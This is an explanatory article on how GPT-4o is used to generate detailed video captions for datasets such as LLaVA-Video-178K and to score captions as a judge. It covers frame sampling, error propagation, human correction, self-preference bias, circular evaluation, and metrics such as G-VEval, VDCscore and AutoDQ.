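# Using GPT-4o to Caption Videos and to Judge the Captions: Methods, Self-Preference and Checks Against People

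## The roles a model can play in captioning and scoring video

A video caption is a written description of what a video shows, unlike subtitles, which transcribe speech. For a long time captions were one sentence long, and those in MSR-VTT, an older collection of captioned clips, average about nine words. Newer captions run to several hundred words. *AuroraCap* (Chai, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method) whose detailed captions average about 500 words for clips of roughly half a minute.

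People write long captions slowly, so since 2024 many research groups have used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write them. Many have also used GPT-4o to grade captions, sometimes in the same study. A high grade may then mean that the caption is good, or only that the model grading it also wrote it or is closely related to the one that did. Distinguishing these explanations requires some terminology and an understanding of what the captions are for.

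### What goes into a detailed caption, and who needs one

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, worked for a year with more than 100 film-makers, game designers and other professionals to decide what a precise caption should cover. They chose five aspects: the subjects, the scene, the motion, the spatial framing (how large things appear, and where in the frame) and the camera. Covering them takes 200 to 400 words, and captioning even a five-second clip can take a person more than ten minutes. Models write faster and more fluently than people, but they confuse left with right, invent objects and describe a moving camera as static.

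Many detailed captions end up as training data. Multimodal models, language models that take images and sometimes sound or video as well as text, learn to connect pictures with words from videos paired with descriptions. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the captions in three training collections and kept the rest of the training the same. Models trained on the new captions did better on most tests; with one collection, the score on a multiple-choice test of video understanding rose from 45.1 to 48.8. Video generators learn from the same kind of pairs to produce video from text. Cen and colleagues re-captioned films, commercials and games, trained the generator Wan further on the new pairs, and found that it followed prompts of up to 400 words more closely.

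Captions also support search and recommendation, and they help people who cannot see the screen. *VideoA11y* (Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, to describe 40,000 videos, giving it 42 guidelines from professional audio description. In the paper's studies, which included 40 blind and low-vision participants, the model's descriptions were better than those of novice describers and about as good as those of trained ones.

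The best caption is not the same for all of these uses. *Moving Alphabet* (2026) reports an experiment with 35 video generators trained on the same videos but with different amounts of false or missing detail in the captions. False details did more harm. Omissions may harm a blind viewer more than they harm a generator, because the viewer can't see what the caption left out. A single score for "caption quality" doesn't show how much weight it gives to each kind of error.

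### GPT-4o receives frames, not video

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), described a model that accepts any mixture of text, audio, images and video. The API, through which researchers' programs send requests, supports fewer formats. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-4o*, lists text and images as input and text as output, with audio and video "not supported". The same page lists the model's snapshots, which are dated versions that stay fixed so that results remain comparable. Researchers can use them only while OpenAI offers them, and it is now withdrawing the model.

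GPT-4o receives a video as a series of still images. OpenAI's *Introduction to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini* (2024) demonstrates this with a recap of a company event. Its code takes one frame per second, which yields 218 images, and sends them to the model with a request for a summary. The summary outlines the visuals but misses details the speakers gave aloud.

Researchers decide how many frames to send, and the number varies widely. *G-VEval* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2025), which uses GPT-4o to grade captions of short clips, sends the first, middle and last frames side by side in one picture. Anything that happens between those frames is missing. If the captioner worked from dozens of frames, the grader can wrongly mark a correct sentence about a brief gesture as made up.

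### Why counting shared words fails

Before researchers used models as graders, they used formulas that compare a candidate caption (the one under evaluation) with a reference caption (one the test treats as correct). BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the shares of the candidate's single words, word pairs, three-word runs and four-word runs that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. CIDEr also counts runs of words, but it gives more weight to rare ones and takes account of agreement among several references.

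Suppose the reference reads "The woman hands the man a set of keys." The candidate "He takes a bunch of keys from her" is correct, but it shares only three of its eight words and one of its seven word pairs with the reference. It shares no run of three words, so its BLEU score is zero. The candidate "The man hands the woman a set of keys" is false, but all nine of its words and six of its eight word pairs match, giving it a BLEU score of 0.43. CIDEr's weighting does not help, because the false caption contains every rare word in the reference.

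With one-sentence captions and several references per clip, some of the differences in wording average out. A caption of several hundred words can be right in far more ways, because each sentence brings another choice of wording, order and what to mention. Chai and colleagues scored sixteen models on their long captions, and BLEU (in its usual four-word form, on a scale of 0 to 100) ranged from 0.79 to 4.06. Those figures cover only the captions of backgrounds and main objects; scores for the other types were close to zero. Their own model gets 21.0 on the one-sentence captions of MSR-VTT. Scores are also low on news video. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested on one broadcaster's archive scored between 0.098 and 0.128 on METEOR, a related measure that also accepts synonyms.

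The BLEU scores were not only low but also ranked the models differently from people. Chai and colleagues had people compare captions and turned their votes into Elo ratings. An Elo rating, a measure that comes from chess, summarizes many head-to-head results as one number per competitor. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. ShareGPT4Video-8B had the lowest BLEU score of the sixteen models but the fourth-highest Elo rating.

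Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, from -1 (one is the reverse of the other) to 1 (they are identical). Kendall's tau, a common version, compares how the two orderings rank each pair of items. The sixteen models in the published results make 120 pairs. BLEU and the human ratings order 74 of them the same way and 46 the opposite way, so tau is (74 − 46)/120, or 0.23. Spearman's rho, also common, compares each item's position in the two lists.

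Chai and colleagues' score, in which a language model checks the caption's content piece by piece, agrees with the human ratings on 85 of the 120 pairs of models, a tau of 0.42. Sixteen models is a small sample and 0.42 is well below 1, but the score is a clear improvement on counting words. Improvements like this led researchers to use models for scoring. A model used this way is called a judge, and it can recognise that "takes from her" and "hands to him" describe the same event. The judge compares the candidate caption with a reference caption in reference-based scoring, and with only the video's frames in reference-free scoring.

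The other attraction of using a model is that it saves human labor. For *CLIP-CC-Bench*, Ali, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had four graduate students describe 200 film clips of 90 seconds each. Writing these reference descriptions took about 150 hours, not counting any grading of candidate captions. Ali and colleagues nonetheless avoid model judges in their benchmark, objecting that the scores vary between runs, that the reasoning is opaque, and that hardly anyone has validated such judges on long descriptions.

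### Six roles

A model can do six jobs in a captioning study, including grading, and the same model can do several of them at once.

1. Captioner under test. The model writes the captions that the study scores. GPT-4o has this role when Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *video-SALMONN 2*, compare it with their own, much smaller captioner.
2. Author of the references. Chai and colleagues had GPT-4o write the descriptions that their benchmark treats as correct, working from closely spaced frames. People then reviewed them, removing inventions and adding what was missing.
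3. Writer of the test questions. Some studies replace grading with a reading test: one model writes questions about the content, and another tries to answer them from the candidate caption alone. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, built such a test for still images, with 25,650 questions from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
4. Judge. The model scores candidate captions or picks the better of two, as GPT-4o does for Tong and colleagues.
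5. Teacher of the captioner under test. Here the model's captions are the training data from which another captioner learned, an arrangement that engineers call distillation. Gao and colleagues began by training their captioner on 78,144 video captions distilled from Gemini 3.0 Pro.
6. Source of reward in training. The captioner writes several captions for one video, a model rates them, and training pushes the captioner towards the ones that rated higher. For Tang and colleagues the rater is GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which lists the events that each caption missed or got wrong.

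Teaching and rewarding happen before testing, so a table of results might not show these roles, even though they matter. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Pro taught the captioner, wrote the references behind its reward, and was then compared with it in the results. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o to split the correct descriptions into single events for the training signal, and later reported that their captioner beat GPT-4o. They had trained the captioner to lower the same kind of error rate that they used to measure caption quality, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4o.

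### Self-preference and circularity

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own captions higher than their quality warrants. If GPT-4o writes better captions than its rivals, a fair judge will also rank them first, so a GPT-4o judge that does the same has not shown bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, a study of image captions, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for asking a model whether its own text is better than another's, because the answer does not separate skill from favouritism.

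Family preference is a judge's tendency to favour captions from models that share its ancestry or training data. Koyama and colleagues offer one explanation for both this and self-preference. A model writes word sequences to which it assigns a high probability, and earlier research found that language models used as judges overrate text to which they assign a high probability. A judge with the same weights as the writer, or related ones, would then overrate the writer's captions even without recognising them.

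A study's design is circular when a model, or one derived from it, supplies both what is tested and part of the test. For example, if GPT-4o wrote the reference captions and the captioner being tested was trained on GPT-4o's captions, the design is circular no matter who or what judges the captions.

A judge's self-preference and the bias from using GPT-4o's captions as references can occur separately. Even a strong self-preference does not distort the results of a study that includes no captions from the judge or related models. Careful human graders with no preference for any model can still favor captioners trained on GPT-4o's captions if they compare each candidate with a GPT-4o reference and never watch the video. They give no credit for a true detail that GPT-4o left out, and a captioner trained on its captions will tend to leave out the same details. Replacing the judge therefore removes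 the original judge's self-preference but not the bias from the reference.

Word-overlap measures have the same limit. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) acknowledges relying heavily on language models for both training data and evaluation, so it adds the word-overlap measures METEOR and ROUGE-L as a check alongside human evaluation. This is a sensible precaution against a judge model favoring its own captions, since a formula doesn't write captions. But if a model wrote the reference captions, these measures reward similarity to that model's wording even more literally than a judge would.

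Huang and colleagues use "circular" more loosely, for any evaluation in which a model grades captions against references that GPT-style models wrote, whoever wrote the candidates. In *Reinforcing Consistency in Video MLLMs with Structured Rewards* (2026), for example, GPT-4o mini grades captions from a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the benchmark whose references GPT-4o wrote. The judge is related to the model that wrote the references, but the captioner is not obviously related to either, so the evaluation is only partly circular. It would be fully circular if the captioner had learned from GPT-4o's captions during training. The score rose from 2.274 to 2.319 on a scale of 0 to 5, a gain small enough that a slight drift towards GPT-4o's style might produce it.

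## Writing video captions with GPT-4o

LLaVA-Video-178K is a training set of 178,510 videos, none longer than three minutes, each with a detailed caption by GPT-4o. To make it, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024, *LLaVA-Video*) chose videos, took still frames from them, asked GPT-4o for partial descriptions and joined these into one caption per video. They then had GPT-4o turn each caption into questions and answers, which they filtered. Some other groups also have people correct the captions. Mistakes can enter at each of these steps, and few of the steps remove them.

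### Choosing videos and frames

Zhang and colleagues wanted videos in which a lot happens, so they used software that detects scene changes to select from ten sources, which together supply more than 40 existing datasets. They kept videos with more than two scenes, a length of 5 to 180 seconds and a resolution above 480p. To exclude slide shows, they dropped videos that averaged more than one scene every two seconds.

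They then took one frame per second. *ShareGPT4Video* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had used far fewer to caption 40,000 videos with GPT-4V. It started with a frame every two seconds and compared each one with the last frame it had kept, using CLIP, a model that can measure how similar two images are in content. It skipped frames that were too similar, which left an average of 0.15 frames per second, or one every 6.7 seconds. LLaVA-Hound, another dataset with GPT-4V captions, used ten frames per video regardless of length.

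Sampling a fixed number of frames works well for short clips but misses most brief events in long videos. Suppose a man takes two seconds to slip a key into his pocket. At one frame per second, two frames show it. If frames are 6.7 seconds apart, the chance that any frame shows it is about 30%. Ten frames from a 12-second clip would always show it, but ten frames spread over a three-minute video are 18 seconds apart, and the chance falls to 11%.

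Chen and colleagues drop near-duplicate frames, so the frames they keep are unevenly spaced and can miss small changes. They keep the new frame after a cut to another room, because the whole image changes, but they are likely to drop a frame in which only a small object, such as a key, has changed. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection, and note that a 30-second video sometimes ended up with only two frames. Their own rate of one frame per second can still miss a blink or a punch, and is too slow for counting quick claps.

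Zhang and colleagues put LLaVA-Hound's average at 0.008 frames per second, which can't be right. Their totals for it, 900,000 videos and 3,000 hours, give 12 seconds per video, so ten frames per video would be nearly one per second. They also report that a model trained on 40,000 of their captions did better than one trained on 40,000 from ShareGPT4Video, but their videos contain more action, so it is hard to say how much the denser sampling helped.

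Dense sampling can create a mismatch between a caption and the frames given to the model trained on it. Zhang and colleagues' model takes at most 64 frames, but the caption of a three-minute video draws on 180, so the model is trained to describe some moments that are missing from its input.

### Prompting

Zhang and colleagues could not use the simplest method, sending all the frames at once, because 180 frames did not fit into one request. Chen and colleagues avoided it because GPT-4V sometimes confused the order of frames sent together, and the problem grew with the number of frames. Tiling the frames into one large image did not fix the order and lost detail. They instead sent two neighbouring frames at a time, along with the previous description, and asked GPT-4V what had changed. GPT-4 then merged the list of changes into a caption.

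The quality of a caption depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. *VC4VG* (Du, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested captions of short stock videos by checking how many questions about each video the caption answered correctly. With the prompt "Please describe this video in detail", captions by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro earned 30% of the available points for camera work and 36% for motion. With a prompt that listed the aspects to cover, the same model earned 59% and 51%. GPT-4o marked the captions, and its marks matched people's more than 80% of the time.

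A prompt may also affect models trained on the captions it produces. Chen and colleagues explicitly asked for panning and zooming in their prompt, then trained ShareCaptioner-Video on the resulting captions. In Du and colleagues' test, ShareCaptioner-Video earned 33% of the camera points and LLaVA-Video-7B earned 19%, although LLaVA-Video-7B did much better overall (46% against 32%). The two models differ in other ways, so the prompt is only one possible reason for the gap in camera points.

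### Joining the descriptions

Zhang and colleagues build a caption at three levels:

- Every 10 seconds, GPT-4o describes the current ten frames. It also receives the latest summary and any descriptions written since then.
- Every 30 seconds, it writes a new summary of the whole video so far, from the previous summary and the last three descriptions.
- At the end, it writes the final caption from the latest summary and any descriptions not yet in it.

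Captioning a three-minute video takes about 25 calls to the model: 18 for descriptions, six for summaries and one for the final caption. Only the descriptions use frames, and the other seven calls use text alone.

The earlier text helps GPT-4o keep track of people. In an example from the paper, the model recognises someone in a later segment as the person it has already described, but fails to do so without the earlier text. The earlier text also carries mistakes forward. Suppose GPT-4o mistakes a torch for a knife in the first ten seconds. The next call receives "a man holds a knife" along with new frames of a man holding something dark, so GPT-4o is likely to write "knife" again. The first summary repeats the mistake, and each later summary builds on the one before. By the end, the text about those ten seconds has been rewritten seven times, and no call after the first has included the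 original frames, which could correct the mistake. If a later frame shows the torch clearly, the caption may end up with both a knife and a torch. Omissions are also permanent, because a summary can't restore a detail that an earlier one dropped.

*GLaVE-Cap* (2025), which presents a captioning method with similar steps, plays down this risk. It argues that most invented details come from reading the frames and that the text-only steps add few, because GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of only 1.5% on a leaderboard for summarising text. If that rate applied independently to each of the seven rewrites, about 10% of three-minute captions would gain at least one invented detail. The larger problem is that the leaderboard measures whether a summary is faithful to its source text, so a summary that repeats a mistaken "knife" from its source would pass.

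### Turning captions into questions

Captions are a small part of LLaVA-Video-178K, which also has 960,000 open-ended questions and 196,000 multiple-choice questions, all with answers. GPT-4o wrote these questions and answers from the captions, without seeing any frames. Zhang and colleagues defined 16 types of question, including ones about causes, counts and the order of events. For each type, they gave GPT-4o a definition, three worked examples and the caption, and asked for at most one question with its answer. They also instructed the model to stay faithful to the caption.

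This turns an error in the caption into an error in the answer key. If the caption calls the torch a knife, the answer to "What is the man holding?" becomes "a knife", and a model in training is penalized for answering correctly. One mistake can affect several questions, since the average video has between six and seven. The filters remove duplicates and answers that begin with phrases like "does not mention", so they can catch an omission in the caption but not an error.

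About a quarter of the questions concern counts, the order of events, speed, direction of motion, or camera movement. Models often get several of these wrong when describing video.

### How often the captions are wrong

Zhang and colleagues do not report an error rate for their captions. Chen and colleagues had ten volunteers check GPT-4V's captions of 100 videos. A caption earned one point for neither omitting nor inventing anything important, one for getting attributes such as colour and size right, and one for describing events as they unfolded. GPT-4V averaged 2.2 out of 3, so a typical caption had something wrong with it.

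The most detailed count comes from newer models. Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, had 21 trained annotators correct 1,144 captions by six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Most of the clips were short, with a median of ten seconds. Each caption had a summary paragraph and a timeline, usually of about four segments with their own descriptions. The annotators rejected 34% of the summaries. They found more errors when they went through the segments one by one:

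| Type of error | Captions affected, reading the summary | Captions affected, reading each segment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact (object, person, action, number, place) | 23.3% | 33.9% |
| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% |
| Camera movement or cut mistaken for an event | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Unsupported claim about intent, emotion or identity | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Wrong order or timing | 0.3% | 1.0% |

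GPT-4o was not among the six models, but it is older and probably does no better. These figures count captions with at least one error of a given type, so a caption with one invented event counts the same as a caption with ten. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for invented and omitted events, also counts errors event by event to distinguish such captions. The distinction matters for LLaVA-Video-178K because a three-minute video has 18 times as much footage as a ten-second clip, which gives its caption many more chances to contain an error.

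The 1% for order and timing is only weak reassurance, because ten seconds leave little room for events to get out of order. *VidOmni-Bench* (2026), which covers videos of varying length and complexity, reports that errors about actions, order and frequency make up a substantial part of what models invent, and that these errors became more common as the videos became more complex. The results differ partly because *VidOmni-Bench* counts a wrong action as a temporal error, while Khedia and colleagues count it as a wrong fact.

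GPT-4o has trouble with the order of events. *GLIMPSE* (2025) used yes-or-no questions about whether one event in a video came before another, each paired with a reversed version. GPT-4o got 52.3% of the original questions right, but it got both questions in a pair right only 28.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% and 25%. Answering questions is a different task from writing captions, but a model with these results seems unlikely to describe a long sequence of events reliably.

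GPT-4o's captions are also weaker on motion than on objects and scenes. *PercepCap* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's precision on VidCapBench, a captioning benchmark, was 61.7 for general content and 41.3 for motion. Precision is, broadly, how much of a caption is correct. GPT-4o was also the judge, so both scores may be too high. Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model, also scored lower on motion (49.5) than on general content (62.8).

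An error about camera movement tends to cause other errors in the caption. In one of Khedia and colleagues' examples, the camera moves forward over small dark balls on a white surface. Gemini 3.1 Pro initially treated the camera as still, and so described the balls as rolling towards the viewer. This error made the summary and all three segments wrong. The wider data fit this pattern. Of 250 captions with exactly four segments, 34 had errors in all four, compared with about 4 expected if errors were independent. But some clips are harder and some annotators stricter, and either would also produce clusters of errors.

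### What human correction catches and misses

People catch many of these errors if they check closely enough. Khedia and colleagues' annotators recorded camera errors nearly five times as often when they read segment by segment as when they read summaries of the same clips. Part of the gap arises because each segment had a separate field for the camera, and a summary that never mentions the camera can't be wrong about it. But the same annotators also recorded every other type of error more often when they read by segment. Of the summaries that annotators accepted without changes, 35% had at least one segment that the same annotator rejected. If people read finished captions only once, a good number of errors will probably survive.

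Cen and colleagues designed their correction process around this problem. Before anyone reads a caption, annotators label easily overlooked details, such as camera shake, shot size and changes of focus. A model drafts a caption from the labels and the video. The annotator then writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model rewrites the caption. They repeat this until the annotator finds nothing more to correct, and then a reviewer checks the result. Annotators earn a bonus for error-free work, and reviewers for finding errors. About 3% of more than 600 applicants were hired.

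The second check made the critiques more useful. Cen and colleagues trained a model on the critiques and tested whether it could tell a corrected caption from its draft, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was 73% with the annotators' unreviewed critiques and 90% with reviewed ones. Critiques from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the video and the draft, were a poor substitute for those written by people, with an accuracy of only 62%.

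Human annotators make some of the same mistakes as models. They mix up left and right when a person faces the camera, because the person's left is on the right of the picture. They can also miss the slight movement of a handheld camera.

Human correction also leaves most of the model's text in place. Khedia and colleagues found that a corrected summary typically kept 93.5% of the words in the model's draft. This is expected, since they had asked annotators to preserve whatever was accurate, but it means that the content, order and wording of a "human-corrected" caption still come largely from the model. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a person's two hands for two people. The annotator changed 58 of the 77 words, yet the new version still describes the person as "with both arms down, sitting on a white marble floor" while wiping a wall.

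The same probably holds for the GPT-4o reference captions in Chai and colleagues' benchmark. Human review made them more accurate but probably left much of GPT-4o's style and selection of details unchanged.

### Newer captioners and the cost of captions

Several recent projects have used Google's Gemini models in place of GPT-4o. Du and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro caption 200,000 videos. They added 21,000 videos of actions that also make sense in reverse, such as opening a door, and gave Gemini short human-checked captions as hints so that it got the direction right. Xu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for about 57,000 videos, and Gao and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Pro. Cen and colleagues instead trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on their corrected captions and used it to caption about 150,000 professional videos.

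Inherited errors remain a problem even with a better captioner. Xu and colleagues have Gemini 3 Flash write a caption, then Gemini 3.1 Pro mark where each object in it appears and when each event happens. Nobody checks these marks by hand, and Xu and colleagues warn that mistakes in them can pass into training. Sending a whole video instead of frames also leaves open how the video is sampled. Khedia and colleagues let the companies that run the models choose the sampling and resolution, and the amount of input per second of video varied twelvefold.

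The main reason to accept GPT-4o's errors is the time people would need to write the captions instead. The students who described 200 film clips for Ali and colleagues needed about 30 hours per hour of video. LLaVA-Video-178K has about 2,000 hours of video, so at that pace its captions would take 60,000 hours to write, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person. At Cen and colleagues' estimate of over ten minutes for a five-second clip, they would take four times as long. Captioning the dataset with GPT-4o took roughly a million calls.

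Training a smaller captioner on the large model's output makes captions even cheaper. ShareCaptioner-Video captioned 4.8 million clips, most of them only a few seconds long, in about 4,000 hours of H100 processor time, or about three seconds per clip. Ten volunteers judged its captions to be about as good as GPT-4V's. They preferred ShareCaptioner-Video's captions in 36.5% of comparisons and GPT-4V's in 37.8%, and were undecided in the rest.

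Correcting a model's draft should take less time than writing a caption from scratch, but there is little data on how much less. Khedia and colleagues did not record how long their corrections took. Cen and colleagues report that writing critiques was faster and more accurate than editing the captions by hand.

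## Scoring video captions with GPT-4o

A judge can give each caption an overall score, check its facts one at a time, or compare two captions and pick the better one. These methods penalize different mistakes, so a caption can do well under one and badly under another. GPT-4o can do all three, although some of the best-known implementations use smaller models.

### One overall score

The simplest approach is to send GPT-4o a caption, along with frames from the video or a reference caption, and ask for a score. Tong and colleagues' G-VEval metric is a careful version of this. Its prompt first explains that a good caption covers the important content accurately and that a caption loses marks for redundancy. It then lists steps such as examining the frames and identifying the main points. GPT-4o must write out its reasons before giving a score from 0 to 100.

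The reasons come before the score because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A score can reflect the reasons only if it follows them. Tong and colleagues tested this and other parts of the prompt on image captions that experts had rated. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.604 with the experts' ratings. The correlation fell to 0.524 when GPT-4o gave a score without reasons, to 0.502 when the prompt left out the list of steps, and to 0.544 when the scale was 1 to 5.

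GPT-4o processes pictures in tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, so when Tong and colleagues join a video's three frames into one picture, they size each frame to fill exactly one tile. They also number the frames so that the model can follow their order.

The score that GPT-4o writes down leaves out some information. Before the model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it could write, and the API can return these probabilities. G-VEval uses them to calculate an expected score:

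E(s) = Σ i × p(i)

Here i is a possible score and p(i) is its probability. Suppose that for one caption GPT-4o gives 70 a probability of 0.5, 75 a probability of 0.3 and 80 a probability of 0.2. The expected score is 35 + 22.5 + 16 = 73.5. For another caption, the probabilities are 0.6 for 70, 0.3 for 65 and 0.1 for 60, so the expected score is 42 + 19.5 + 6 = 67.5. The most likely score is 70 for both captions, so their written scores would probably tie, but their expected scores differ by six points.

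On the image captions, using the expected score instead of the written one raised the correlation modestly, from 0.591 to 0.604. The gain was larger, from 0.548 to 0.586, on a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts less for ties. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from breaking ties.

An exact calculation would also average over all the reasons GPT-4o might have written, since different reasons can lead to different scores. This gives p(i) = Σ p(i|R) × p(R), where R is one possible set of reasons. Tong and colleagues use a single set, because the expected score had a variance of only 0.0144 between sets. The paper's examples show scores as fractions, such as 0.703. If the variance is in the same units, the standard deviation is 0.12, or 12 points out of 100, twice the gap between the two captions above. Averaging several scores for each caption would reduce this noise but multiply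 the cost.

Tong and colleagues compared G-VEval with human ratings on two sets of video captions, the existing VATEX-EVAL and their own MSVD-Eval. For MSVD-Eval, they had experts rate each caption's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and relevance. The table shows Kendall's tau, using the average of the four ratings for MSVD-Eval.

| Scoring method | VATEX-EVAL | MSVD-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR (word overlap) | 0.164 with one reference, 0.276 with nine | 0.454 |
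| G-VEval, frames only | 0.394 | 0.596 |
| G-VEval, references only | – | 0.604 |
| G-VEval, frames and references | 0.449 with one reference, 0.481 with nine | 0.629 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.394 means that the judge and the human raters ordered about 70% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.629 means about 81%. G-VEval clearly beats word overlap on both sets, but the higher figures for MSVD-Eval are probably partly due to easier material. MSVD-Eval has only 150 clips (200 according to the paper's appendix), and one model, Video-LLaMA, wrote all the captions in answer to the question "What is the person doing?" Tong and colleagues deliberately included both typical failures and acceptable captions, which are easier to rank than captions of similar quality. METEOR also does much better on this set.

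G-VEval's agreement with the experts on accuracy was 0.553 when it had only three frames and 0.604 when it had only references. On completeness, it was 0.497 and 0.542. Written descriptions of the whole clip were a better guide to what happened than three frames from it. Frames alone did better on conciseness (0.622 against 0.552), which needs less knowledge of the events.

References can also mislead the judge. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the caption for a photograph is "A man scales a rock in the forest." People scored it 0.8, and GPT-4o scored it 0.83 from the photograph alone. With only the references, which describe the climber but not the forest, GPT-4o scored it 0.563.

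An overall score works best for short captions with one clear mistake. Tong and colleagues also tested G-VEval on FOIL, a collection of image captions paired with copies that contain a mismatch with the image. With one reference caption, G-VEval picked the correct caption 97.8% of the time.

Long captions are harder to score this way, because almost all of them contain some mistake. Chai and colleagues tried an older metric in which ChatGPT compares a whole caption with a reference and decides whether it is correct. ChatGPT accepted between 6% and 64% of captions that described only the background, depending on the captioner. It accepted at most 3.3% of any captioner's detailed descriptions of the whole video, so the results could hardly separate good captioners from bad ones.

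A scale from 0 to 100 would allow finer distinctions, but a score of 70 could still mean one serious error or many small omissions. *Tarsier* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) similarly criticizes asking ChatGPT for ratings from 1 to 5 because the meaning of each rating is ambiguous. Tong and colleagues designed G-VEval for clips under ten seconds and suggest splitting longer videos into scenes.

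### Checking facts one at a time

Judging a caption is easier when the task is split into many small decisions. Chai and colleagues' VDCscore does this with a reading-comprehension test, and Wang and colleagues' AutoDQ compares lists of events. Both methods score the candidate caption against a reference without using the video, so the judge can be a cheap text model. VDCscore uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and AutoDQ uses GPT-3.5.

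VDCscore belongs to VDC, a benchmark of 1,027 videos. Each video has a short reference caption, a detailed one, and separate ones for the background, the main object and the camera. GPT-4o drafted them and people corrected them, so GPT-4o's habits can affect the test even though Llama does the marking. Scoring takes three steps:

1. Llama writes 20 open questions with short answers from the reference caption. Chai and colleagues do this once, so that every captioner faces the same questions.
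2. Llama answers the questions using only the candidate caption.
3. Llama compares each answer with the expected one, marks it right or wrong and rates its quality. The final scores are averages over all the questions.

AutoDQ belongs to DREAM-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 clips from films, animation, stock footage, YouTube and short-video platforms. The clips last about nine seconds on average, and each contains at least one event that a single frame can't identify. People wrote the references, which average 59 words and about six events. The steps are:

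1. The judge lists up to ten events from the reference and up to ten from the candidate. Each event has to be an action, in no more than ten words. Static details, camera movements and cuts do not count.
2. The judge checks each event in one list against the other full description and labels it as supported, contradicted or neither.
3. Recall is the share of the reference's events that the candidate supports. Precision is the share of the candidate's events that the reference supports. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

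An invented example shows how differently the two methods can score the same caption. The reference reads: "A woman in a red coat opens a shop door. She drops her keys, picks them up and goes inside. A dog follows her. The camera stays still." The candidate reads: "A woman in a blue coat opens a shop door. She drops her keys, picks them up and goes inside. She switches on the light and waves to someone in the street. The camera pans left." In the video, she switches on the light, which the reference leaves out, but she never waves.

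VDCscore would use 20 questions, but five are enough to show the method:

| Question | Expected answer | Answer from the candidate | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the woman's coat? | Red | Blue | Wrong |
| What does she drop? | Her keys | Her keys | Right |
| Where does she go? | Into the shop | Into the shop | Right |
| What animal follows her? | A dog | No answer | Wrong |
| How does the camera move? | It stays still | It pans left | Wrong |

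The candidate scores 40%. The wrong coat colour lowers the score as much as the missing dog does. The invented wave does not affect it, because the questions come only from the reference. A captioner can therefore improve its score by writing more, even if some of the additions are false.

AutoDQ finds five events in the reference: the woman opens the door, drops her keys, picks them up and goes inside, and the dog follows. The candidate supports four of them, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. The candidate has six events, of which the reference supports four, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. F1 is 0.73. The coat and the camera don't affect this score. The wave lowers precision, as it should, but so does the light, even though it is in the video. This is because AutoDQ's precision measures agreement with the reference, which is the same as accuracy only if the reference is complete.

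AutoDQ can also miss mistakes in the order of events. If the candidate has the woman drop her keys after she goes inside, each event still matches something in the reference, so the score would probably stay the same.

These limits affect how to read published results, such as GPT-4o's precision of 43.4%, recall of 35.7% and F1 of 39.2 on DREAM-1K. Its captions left out almost two thirds of the events that people had recorded. About 57% of the events in its captions were not supported by the references, but some of these may have happened in the videos and be missing from the references. A second person's description would not score 100% either, so scoring such descriptions would show how much of the gap is the captioner's fault.

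F1 scores from different judges are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 snapshot that was no longer available to Xu and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 instead. Under that judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 38.2, slightly below GPT-4o's score from 2024, but this does not show that the much newer model writes worse captions. Xu and colleagues also label the same DREAM-1K figures as precision in one table and recall in another, so only F1 is safe to use.

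### How much a model can score without seeing the video

As a check on VDC, Chai and colleagues tested two language models that never received the video. These models scored 20.1% and 23.1% on the detailed captions. The best captioner they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 43.1%. Video-ChatGPT-7B, which did receive the video, scored 24.6%, only 1.5 points above the better of the two text-only models.

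Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 43% on VDC is therefore less impressive than it sounds. If 23% is the floor, the model covered only about a quarter of the distance from there to a perfect score. Subtracting the floor also makes the differences between captioners look larger. A score of 43% is less than twice a score of 25%, but it is more than ten times as far above the floor (20 points compared with 1.5).

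The answers to some of the questions seem easy to guess. In Chai and colleagues' example of the question-writing step, the expected answer to "What is the effect of shaky shots in the video?" is "realism and immersion". This wording comes from the reference caption and doesn't describe anything a viewer can see. A language model could produce it without any video by following the usual style of such captions. The prompt for the reference captions encouraged this style. It included instructions to describe mood and emotional connection, as well as sounds, although GPT-4o received only still frames.

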